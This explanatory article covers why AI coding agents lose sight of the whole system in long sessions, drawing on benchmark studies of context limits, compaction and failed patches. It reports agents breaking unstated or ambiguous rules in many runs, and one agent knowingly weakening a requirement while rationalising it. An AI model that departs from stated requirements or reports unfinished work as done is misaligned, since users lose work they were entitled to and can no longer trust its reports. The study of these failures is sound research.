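# How AI coding agents narrow their focus and lose sight of the whole system in long sessions

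## What a coding agent sees during a long session

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing test in the billing module", and the agent then works on it for minutes or hours without further help.

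A recurring fault of coding agents in long sessions is that they repair the error in front of them while breaking, forgetting or never opening some other part of the program. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, saw this in 2025 while building more than fifteen applications with five agents and app-building tools, two of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Failures increased as the number of files grew. An agent would edit the wrong component, or change one component and forget others that had to change with it. The group published no failure rates, so this is evidence that the fault exists, but not much evidence of how common it is. Sonnet 4.5 is also an old model now.

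Agents have improved a great deal since. A common measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working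 week, though they still fell short of people where the work called for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only takes in and produces text. A separate program, the harness, opens files and runs tests for it. The harness also supplies the model's tools, selects the text the model sees and runs the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, and other agents work in much the same way.

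The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the developer keeps on file, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

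For a failing test, the first call to the model might contain only the setup and the user's request, and the model returns a command to run the tests. The second call contains all of that plus the error message, and the model returns a command to open the file named in the error. The third adds the file's contents, and the model returns an edit. The fourth adds confirmation of the edit, and the model returns a command to rerun the tests. The fifth adds a passing result, and the model returns a message saying it has fixed the problem.

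The model keeps no memory between these calls. Codex sends the full history every time, and each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The agent can therefore use only the information about a project that is in the current prompt or comes from the model's training. If no tool call has opened a file, the prompt doesn't include that file's contents.

The model also decides when to stop. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the Copilot harness as "purely mechanical": it runs the tools the model asks for and calls the model again, with no hidden calls to plan or to check whether the work is complete. When Copilot runs unattended and the model stops without marking the task complete, the harness does insert a message telling the model to continue. But this only checks whether the model has declared the task finished, not whether the edit is any good. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable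 Coding Agents* (2026) cites 1,750 trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's actions and their results) from four models on 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work in every trial, and an external check accepted 44% of it.

### What fits in the context window

Language models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

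A million-token context window can hold only a small part of a large codebase. If a line of code takes ten tokens (an assumption, since the true figure varies by language and style), 100,000 lines would fill the window and leave no room for the agent to work. Several of the results that Jarmak reviews come from repositories of millions to tens of millions of lines, which at the same rate would fill between ten and several hundred windows.

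So the agent reads only part of the code. It searches for a name, opens the files where the name occurs and follows references from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "just in time" loading, in which the agent keeps file paths and fetches the contents only when it needs them. Claude Code puts a project's instruction file into the prompt at the start and finds nearly everything else by searching. This is sensible, and probably the only way to work at that scale, but searching misses whatever the agent doesn't look for. Jarmak points out that if an agent leaves out a file when it picks candidates, every later step of inspection and editing has to do without that file.

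Meanwhile the history keeps growing, as test logs, file listings and abandoned attempts pile up in it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, give an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem for one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on a benchmark called SWE-rebench. (If that total counts the re-sent history afresh at each call, as token bills usually do, the average call carried about 52,000 tokens.)

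Before the window overflows, the harness has to free space by compaction, which means replacing the older part of the session with a summary or deleting it. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in 2025, the model summarises the session history, keeping architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and discarding redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently.

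After a hundred steps on one bug, the five most recent files are likely to be the ones around that bug, so the agent has to rely on the summary for the rest of the system. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. Probably no summariser can avoid this completely, because it has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need.

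Li and colleagues show that a badly timed summary can erase an agent's progress. In one example, a search agent had to verify four facts before it could answer a question. A summary on a fixed schedule erased the verified facts partway through, and the model guessed wrongly. They also gave competition mathematics problems to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with twelve summaries along the way, and tracked how its answers changed after each one. Wrong answers became right 1,486 times, and right answers became wrong 1,009 times. Summarizing helped on balance, but about 40% of the changes were for the worse. These were not coding tasks, so the rates may not carry over, but a coding agent faces the same risk of losing something it had already worked out.

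### Text that fits and still goes unused

A bigger window would remove some of the need for compaction. It would not guarantee that the model uses what is in the window.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, the model assigns weights to the tokens before it, and text with a higher weight has more influence on what comes next. This is how a comment reading "all amounts are in cents" can affect a line of code that the model writes hundreds of pages later. But the weights are shares of a fixed total, so every added page competes with that comment for weight. The number of possible token pairs also grows with the square of the length, so a thousand tokens make a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion. Anthropic adds that training data contains far more short texts than long ones, so models are less well trained to connect distant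 passages. It says that precision therefore declines gradually, not suddenly. Researchers call this decline context degradation, or "context rot", and have measured it in experiments that vary the length of the input.

Old text in the context can also do harm. Li and colleagues point out that a model that solves a problem from a clean start often fails when its input includes its own earlier, flawed reasoning. A coding session may contain forty pages about one failing test and a single line about currency, and some of those pages may follow a wrong theory.

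It is less clear how far this still applies to the newest models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Anthropic was describing its own product, but it was directly claiming that the problem has shrunk, and older measurements cannot refute that.

### Cents, dollars and three callers

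An invented example helps here, because people often run together three things that can happen separately.

A shop's program has a function that returns the total of an order in cents, so a $19.99 order comes back as 1999. The checkout, the subscription renewals and the telephone orders all call this function and pass the number to a payment company that expects cents. A test fails because it expected 19.99 and got 1999. The agent opens the test, opens the function, adds a division by 100 and runs the test again. The test passes and the agent reports the task done. From then on, all three callers charge about 20 cents for a $19.99 order.

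When an agent's focus narrows, it reads and edits more of the code around the latest error and less of the rest of the system. This shift is visible in this trajectory, where the agent opened two files, ran one test and never searched for other uses of the function.

An edit shows loss of global context when it fails to respect the system's requirements, earlier decisions or the links between its parts. Here, the edit did not account for three callers that count in cents. The agent may never have opened those callers, it may have read them two hours earlier and lost the detail in compaction, or their code may still have been in the context window without affecting the edit. All three cases produce the same wrong charges but need different remedies. An instruction to search for every caller would help an agent that had never opened them, but would help much less if their code was already in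 its prompt.

The damage elsewhere in the system is the wrong charges, which somebody can find only by running the callers or waiting until the accounts don't add up.

Narrow focus, lost details and broken code can each occur without the others. If nothing else had called the function, the same narrow session would have done no harm. An agent can read the entire billing module carefully and still lose the detail about cents. An agent that has all three callers in view can still make a mistake when updating one of them. Counting broken tests therefore does little to explain why they broke, and finding that agents keep rereading the same file does not establish that anything broke.

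If the test itself is wrong because its writer assumed that the function returned dollars, the right repair is to change one line in the test and leave the function as it is. If the shop is moving to dollars, the function and all three callers have to change. This is a branching problem, meaning a task with several plausible readings, causes or designs, where each choice changes what has to happen next. The error message is the same in both cases. The best evidence is in the callers, which all count in cents, and that suggests the test is wrong. An agent that never opened the callers has chosen a fix without seeing any sign that another was possible.

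### How benchmarks grade the work

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2024, and many later benchmarks follow its method. Each task starts from a real problem report in an open-source project and the change that human developers made to resolve it, called the reference patch. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the patch. After the agent finishes its edits, the grader runs tests that the agent cannot see. Some of these tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, and they check that the agent has solved the reported problem. Others passed both before and after, and they catch regressions, meaning changes that break working code. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

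The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators can estimate it by running each task several times and averaging the success rates across tasks. This average can hide large differences between tasks. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

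If the hidden tests in this kind of grading included the one that expects 19.99, the shop agent's patch would pass it. The grading would catch the wrong charges only if the shop's developers had written a test that sends a realistic order through one of the three callers. Without such a test, the task would count as solved. If the agent had instead concluded that the test was wrong and left the function alone, it would have failed, even with good reasons, because the hidden tests were written in advance for one reading of the task.

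A benchmark of single bug fixes also stops too early, because the agent never has to build on its own patch. The agent starts from code that people have maintained and makes one change. A mix-up between cents and dollars may cause no problem until the next feature uses the amount. Columbia DAPLab similarly criticizes benchmarks built on unit tests (tests of small pieces of code in isolation) and one-shot coding, because people build applications step by step and the components have to work together. Some newer benchmarks give the agent a series of requests, each starting from the code it left after the previous one.

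Longer tasks do not solve this problem by themselves. METR designed the tasks behind its time horizons to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and it has found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. That is a fair way to compare agents with people, but if a newcomer can finish a task without knowing the project, the task is a poor test of whether an agent has lost track of it.

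## Agents that reach the right code and then spoil it

A failed hidden test shows that a session went wrong, but not where. In the cents-and-dollars example, the agent broke the payments because it never opened the callers. In many real failures, though, the agent finds the file that needs changing, works on it for a long time and still submits a wrong patch.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs from three agents on two sets of SWE-bench tasks, Lite and Verified. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both sets, by 12.6% to 82.5%. Most failed patches changed every file that the reference patch changed, though the share was lower on Verified (59% to 67%) than on Lite (72% to 81%).

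The difference in length between failed and successful runs is poor evidence that agents get lost in long sessions. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome. When the paper compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps on average against 39.6. Stronger agents may simply work more thoroughly, so this doesn't prove that extra steps help.

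### Scoring a run against the reference patch

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models) in three harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent). The agents worked on the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 382 tasks from PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

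Their method, TRAJEVAL, divides each run into three stages. The search stage covers the files the agent opened, the read stage the functions it saw and the edit stage the functions it changed. At each stage, TRAJEVAL compares the set $A$ that the agent reached with the set $R$ of files or functions that the reference patch changed:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|}$$

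Precision is the share of the agent's choices that were in the reference patch. Recall is the share of the reference patch that the agent reached.

Suppose the shop moves to dollars, and the human developers change the order-total function and its three callers, which are in four separate files. An agent opens eight files, including those for the total, the checkout and the renewals. Its search precision is 3/8, or 0.375, and its search recall is 3/4, or 0.75. It reads twelve functions, including the total, checkout and renewal functions, for a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.75. Then it edits the total, the checkout and one unrelated function, for an edit precision of 2/3 and an edit recall of 2/4, or 0.5.

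TRAJEVAL assigns a failed run to the first stage at which recall falls below 0.5. If recall stays at 0.5 or above at every stage, the run is classed as having edited the right functions but written the wrong code, a category that Kim and colleagues call Edit-Quality. The shop agent only just falls into this category, although it never opened the telephone orders and left the renewals in cents. Real cases like this are possible, since the average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified touches about two functions, and an agent that edits one of two has a recall of 0.5. The category can therefore include agents that lost the global context.

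On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models had edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failures, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. The two weakest models failed more often at the earlier stages. On PolyBench, the pattern changed even for the strong models. GPT-5 in SWE-agent had edited the right functions in only 31% of its failures and had fallen short at searching or reading in 60%. Reaching the right code and then getting it wrong is therefore the typical failure on SWE-bench's Python projects, but apparently not on every benchmark.

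### How 914 patches failed

Kim and colleagues then took the 914 Edit-Quality failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and sorted them with a fixed rule. In SWE-agent, the model usually edits a file by supplying a passage of old text and the new text to put in its place. The rule uses three numbers:

- the share of the lines deleted by the reference patch that also appear in the agent's edits
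- the share of the tokens added by the reference patch that the agent's edits reproduce
- the number of replacement edits the agent made to the right file

A run counts as "near-correct corrupted" if both shares are above one half. It counts as "confused thrashing" if it edited the right file at least three times but its edits resemble the reference patch too little to fit any of the overlap categories. Kim and colleagues call both patterns "coherence collapse".

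| Category | Share of the 914 | What the label is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic error | 33.0% | Right place, wrong logic |
| Confused thrashing | 29.1% | Repeated edits that never settle on a fix |
| Intra-file mislocalization | 17.6% | Right file, wrong function |
| Near-correct corrupted | 10.6% | A nearly correct edit, later spoiled |
| Scope or completeness | 7.9% | Only part of the problem understood or fixed |
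| Execution gap | 1.8% | Right file read but never edited |

Neither of the coherence-collapse rules checks that the agent spoiled anything, so they are weaker than their names suggest. An agent that builds an original solution in three orderly edits, and gets it wrong, counts as thrashing. Kim and colleagues compared the 97 near-correct runs more closely with the reference patch. Five had at some point contained an identical change, ignoring details such as spacing, 25 had come near it, 66 matched it only in part, and one was different. Those five are the clearest cases of an agent reaching the reference solution and losing it, out of 914 Edit-Quality failures and 1,607 failures overall.

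The two steps of the analysis also conflict. The 914 runs include only those that edited at least half of the right functions, yet the second step classifies 19% of them as having edited the wrong function or never having edited the file. Perhaps the two steps process the logs differently. Without those runs, the share of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent that edited the right functions would fall from 68% to about 53%.

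The rule's labels match human judgment fairly well. A second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's labels, and the two agreed on 90 once the categories were merged into three. In all ten disagreements, the human chose coherence collapse and the rule did not, so the rule may undercount it. But small changes to the thresholds moved coherence collapse's share anywhere from 36% to 56%. For GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, semantic errors were slightly more common than coherence collapse, at 34.2% against 33.3%.

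### A correct patch lost in fourteen steps

One of the five identical patches came from Qwen3-32B, working on Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's CharField class, which handles text fields, attached a maximum-length check even when a field had no maximum. The reference patch adds a condition that attaches the check only if a maximum exists.

At step 34 the agent made exactly this change. Kim and colleagues later ran the patch from that step through the full test suite, and it passed.

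But the agent carried on, and fourteen steps later it tried to make the same fix again, this time giving a longer passage as the text to replace. That passage included a neighbouring line that stores the field's collation (the rules for sorting and comparing its text). The replacement left that line out, which broke the setup of CharField. The agent's final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug and no working change to Django.

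The agent could have avoided this mistake without checking a distant file or recalling an earlier requirement, because the line it deleted was right beside the one it was fixing. The second edit was also unnecessary.

A run by GPT-5 on another Django task is an example of thrashing. The task was to work out which century a two-digit year belongs to. The agent found the right file and tried to edit it four times. The first two edits took wrong approaches, and the next two failed because they tried to replace text that the agent's earlier edits had already changed. The agent then gave up on the file, and its final patch changed an unrelated one. In this case, the agent did lose track of the current state of the file it was editing.

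Testing an agent's patches shows how often it loses a correct one more reliably than measuring how closely they resemble a reference patch. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step of a run, then ran the hidden tests on each distinct version. Among runs that reached a correct patch, 1% to 8% ended with a broken one, depending on the model and benchmark. For GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model than those in Kim and colleagues' study, the figure was 4%, and in another 8% of runs the model broke the fix and then repaired it. A rough calculation from the published solve rates suggests that lost patches explain 1% to 8% of all failures in the four main settings, so most failing agents never had a correct patch.

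Cim and colleagues also found that agents do a lot of work after the fix is in place. Tests and other checks made up 48% to 63% of these later steps, and exploring the code made up another 15% to 29%. Further edits to the source made up only 2% to 6% in most settings. An agent that always stopped at its first correct patch would lose nothing on the benchmark, but it has no access to the hidden tests that would identify that patch. Some of the extra work is also useful outside a benchmark. In the shop, one more search might have turned up the three callers.

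### Length and the two kinds of collapse

If agents spoil good patches because their context gets too long, longer runs should contain more spoiled patches. Kim and colleagues tested this on the 914 failures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they show no tendency to do so.

Longer runs were no more likely to contain a nearly correct edit that the agent later spoiled, though they had more steps between the two edits. The correlation between length and these near-correct corrupted runs was 0.001, and their share of failures stayed at about 10% to 11% in every quarter of the runs, from shortest to longest. Thrashing had a correlation with length of 0.34, and its share of failures rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter to 52.9% in the longest.

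This is evidence against context degradation as the main cause of corruption, at least in sessions of this size. GPT-5 averaged about 31 tool calls per task in SWE-agent and the Qwen3-Coder models about 50, so the data provide little evidence about sessions that last for hours. Kim and colleagues also measured length in steps, so they could not separate the effect of more text from the effect of more work.

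The link between thrashing and length is harder to interpret. A long history may confuse an agent until it starts to thrash, but an agent that can't find a fix will also keep trying, which makes the run long. Kim and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which causes which, but suggest that these agents probably run longer because they are thrashing. A run also needs at least three edits to count as thrashing, and a short run has less room for them, so some correlation would appear even if length did no harm.

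### Checkpoints, agreement and a record of past work

Kim and colleagues examined two remedies. One is to save a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the tests, so that a later edit can't destroy the working code. They ran the five patches that matched the reference through the benchmark's tests, and all of them passed, so checkpoints would have recovered all five tasks.

That result was almost certain in advance, because a copy of the reference patch should pass the same tests as the patch itself. Kim and colleagues did not rerun the agents with checkpoints switched on. Some of the tests were also hidden ones, which a working agent would not have. It would have only the project's existing tests, which may well pass before the fix too, and the tests it writes itself, and agents are often poor judges of their own work. Kim and colleagues treat the five as proof that the idea can work, and say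 it could recover at most 30 of the 97 near-correct runs. They also estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

The other remedy is to tell the agent when it opens a relevant file. In a preliminary experiment, whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changed, the harness sent a message confirming that the file was relevant. This raised pass@1 by 4.6 percentage points from 66.0%. Real users don't have the reference patch, so Kim and colleagues replaced it with agreement among models. GPT-5 got the message when it opened a file that at least three of the six other models had also opened in their own attempts at the task.

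With this signal, GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the tasks, a gain of 3.0 points. It solved 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the evidence that they helped is suggestive but not strong. Only about half of the files the models agreed on were in the reference patch, so some messages probably pointed GPT-5 to the wrong files.

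GPT-5 had already edited the right functions in most of its failed runs, so it is a little odd that confirming a location helped at all. The message may help by discouraging an agent from abandoning the right file, as GPT-5 did with the two-digit years.

*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more direct remedy for agents that lose track of their own work. Its program, Ledger, wraps the agent and records what it has read, changed and tried. After an edit, Ledger warns the model that its earlier view of the file may be out of date. If the model requests a file it has already read and that hasn't changed, Ledger points it to the earlier result. On SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised GPT-5 mini's solve rate from 56.2% to 64.2% and cut costs by 28.9%. MiniMax M2.5 rose from 75.8% to 81.0%. These gains are larger than the one from agreement among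 models, and Ledger uses only information that any harness already has. The higher solve rates don't show that thrashing became rarer, but GPT-5 lacked this kind of warning about stale text when its third and fourth edits failed.

### What the reference patch leaves out

TRAJEVAL treats the reference patch as the only right answer about where to edit. In defense of this, Kim and colleagues report that in 93.7% of the 350 tasks that two or more models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. But Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 21% to 34% of their successful patches changed all the functions in the reference patch, although more than 90% changed all the right files. Models can agree with each other and still differ from the reference, but Kim and colleagues also report that only 8.6% of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8. The two studies probably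 identify functions in different ways. Until someone reconciles them, figures about the right functions are less reliable than figures about the right files.

The reference patch contains only what the developers changed, which is a bigger problem for judging whether agents lose sight of the system. In the shop example, the evidence that the test was wrong was in the callers, but the correct repair didn't change them. TRAJEVAL would therefore give an agent lower precision for reading them.

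Kim and colleagues also tried a wider measure of relevant code, which added the functions that call the patched code or are called by it, along with their files. This made the set of files nearly twelve times larger. Average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and almost all failures were now counted as search failures. They kept the narrow measure because the wide one no longer separated different kinds of failure. But the results did show that agents rarely open all the directly connected code, even on tasks they solve. Either these tasks seldom require it, or the tests seldom check for the damage. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) uses a measure between the two, based on code that people marked by hand as relevant to each of 1,136 tasks. On that measure, sophisticated harnesses brought only marginal gains in finding the relevant code.

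Overlap with a reference patch is also a poor guide to why an agent's code is wrong. Mehtiyev and Assunção read trajectories for twelve tasks that need only a small change to one file but that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten of the twelve tasks, they put the fix in the wrong part of the design or misjudged how far it should reach. In one task, matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent edited four files that handle display, while the reference patch changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent abandoned a correct fix in only one of the twelve tasks. A checkpoint would not prevent the more common failure, in which the agent found the right file but misjudged how the parts of the system fit together.

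*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a way to test such explanations. For each failed patch, two researchers each wrote an edit that made it pass all the tests and meet the task's requirements. They used these edits to identify the defect, then searched the trajectory for a false belief that could have led to it. Next, they replayed the run to just before submission, corrected the belief and let the agent revise its patch. If the defect disappears, that is better evidence of the cause than a count of matching tokens.

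A model whose patch matches the reference exactly may also have already seen the answer. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. It tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, none of which Kim and colleagues used. The CharField fix is also short enough for a model to work out without having seen it. But an agent that had recalled a fix without understanding it might well fail to recognise that its work was finished.

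Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since risen close to the maximum. GPT-5 solved 66.0% of the tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, dated 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. A score of 97% leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so current models no longer make most of the failures that Kim and colleagues classified.

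It is unclear how much of this is better engineering. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those. Some of the faults may be easy to get around, but having seen the answers before would also help explain such a score.

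Newer models also edit code differently. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs and found that GPT-5.6 Sol used 12.8 actions per task in a generic harness, compared with 24.4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its edits by running short Python scripts. The sorting rule in *Coherence Collapse* counts only replacement edits, so it would miss most of these and could label an agent that had edited the file as one that never touched it. Running the hidden tests on every saved patch, as Cim and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the result does not depend on how the edit was made.

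## Tasks with several possible readings or causes

An agent can find the right file, edit it carefully and still fail because it misread the request or blamed the wrong cause. In the shop example, dividing by 100 is a sensible fix if the function should return dollars, but the agent assumed that it should before seeing any of the callers. This ambiguity can come from the request itself or arise later, when an error message fits several explanations.

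### Requests with something missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with incomplete requests. They adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made seven versions of each. One version is fully specified. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent may touch) are ambiguous or missing.

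In the full version of a file-counting task, for example, the agent must give an exact line count. In the ambiguous-goal version, it must give a suitable summary, and the missing-goal version names the file without specifying an output. For a sales report, the ambiguous-context version replaces the instruction about the authoritative data source with a vague reference to the available sources, and the missing-context version omits this guidance. In a scheduling task, the ambiguous-constraint version forbids clearly secret material but describes the profile-reading tools as resources for the job, and the missing-constraint version omits the ban.

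The same automatic check graded all seven versions. To succeed, an agent had to finish the task its user intended and obey the rules of the full version, including any that its own version left out. Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all.

| Version | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
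| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents succeeded on average 19.7% of the time over the six incomplete versions, about a quarter of the rate with full information. Agents with an unclear goal mostly failed to finish. Agents with unclear context used about 67,000 more tokens per run than agents with full information, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible data sources. When the constraints were unclear, agents usually finished the job but often broke them.

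The zero in the last row overstates the agents' failure, because they had to obey a rule that nobody had told them. The ambiguous-constraint version is a fairer test of judgment. Agents could read some form of the rule, and they still broke it in more than half of the runs. The scoring is also strict about goals. An agent that gave a reasonable summary of the file failed if the user had wanted a line count.

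Models that did better on fully specified tasks did not necessarily do better on incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information but the lowest on the incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

The agents could have asked. In a harness called NullClaw they did so in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, and in the other three harnesses in only 8.5% to 10.7%. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what an answer would have been worth:

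$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)\,J+C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $C$ is 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if not. $F$ is the average success of the same model, in the same harness, on the fully specified version of the same task. If the agent didn't ask, the run keeps its own result. If the agent asked and then failed, but two of three matched runs on the fully specified version succeeded, the failed run counts as two thirds of a success.

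By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. If the tasks they asked about were typical, that 3.2-point gain means agents asked questions in roughly 4% of the missing-constraint runs. Across all six versions, average success would have risen from 19.7% to 28.6%, recovering about a sixth of the success lost to missing information. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes every answer supplied everything the agent lacked.

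### The same wrong reading every time

A user might try to detect an ambiguous request by running the model several times and comparing the results. If the request has two readings, some runs should follow one and some the other. Several published methods for finding unclear requests depend on this.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that it often fails. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on small programming problems. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts agreed with one another but were all wrong, because they returned the largest number of either kind and the tests required the largest whole number.

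To find such cases, Richter and Papadakis sampled programs one at a time and ran them on the same inputs. As soon as two programs gave different outputs, they stopped and recorded that the model had produced more than one reading. If $k$ programs in a row behaved identically, they could say with confidence $1-\delta$ that the next program had at most a probability $\epsilon$ of behaving differently, where

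$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

This formula requires 29 matching programs for 95% confidence that a different reading would turn up at most a tenth of the time. Three or four matching programs are therefore weak evidence that a model has only one reading, and no number of them can establish that the reading is right.

Models settled on a single wrong behaviour in about 3% of the problems in HumanEval, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, three standard sets of programming problems. On deliberately unclear versions of the MBPP problems, the rate rose above 50%. The LiveCodeBench figure may partly reflect difficulty, since a model can understand a hard problem and still repeat the same mistake. The rates may not apply to coding sessions, because the problems involved single functions and the models were not working as agents, which can look for evidence in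 the code.

Repeating the whole task did not often produce a correct result in AM-Bench either. GPT-5.6 Luna failed all three attempts in 79% of the incomplete cases. The attempts may have failed in different ways, but a user who ran the agent three times would usually have had no correct result to choose from.

### Settling for less than the requirement

An agent can also think of the right reading and then abandon it. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) define specification satisficing as when an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, commits to another that does not, and has a reason for finding the second choice acceptable. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that seems good enough.

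Their main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into structured objects. The task was to let the library keep the fields that convert properly when others fail. A method called `refine` should then accept new data and repair the failed fields "while preserving structured fields". For example, if an order has a valid quantity of 3 and an unreadable price, and the new data contains a correct price and a quantity of 5, `refine` should use the new price but keep the quantity of 3.

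The agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, correctly planned at first to apply new data only to the failed fields. But under that plan, a failed field that got no new data would lose its original error message. To keep the message, which the task didn't require, the agent switched to merging all the old input with all the new, which lets the 5 overwrite the 3. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and then found an interpretation of "preserving" that allowed it. The finished code failed two of 69 tests, so the agent failed the task.

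This agent quoted the requirement while deciding to depart from it, so it had not lost track of the requirement in a long history. A larger context window would probably have made no difference.

Wang and Zhang describe four kinds of reasons why an agent may decide to treat a requirement differently from what the task stated. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some cases will never arise, decide that a weaker version is good enough, or see a conflict with another requirement and weaken one of the two. To look for all four, they asked agents where they had made such choices on the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna reported them in 61 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105.

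These counts are a poor measure of how often satisficing causes failures. Asking the question encourages the agent to find something to report, and the counts include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems labelled the reports, and a person checked only the labels on which they disagreed. The labels also do not show whether the final code broke each requirement.

### When to ask and when to assume

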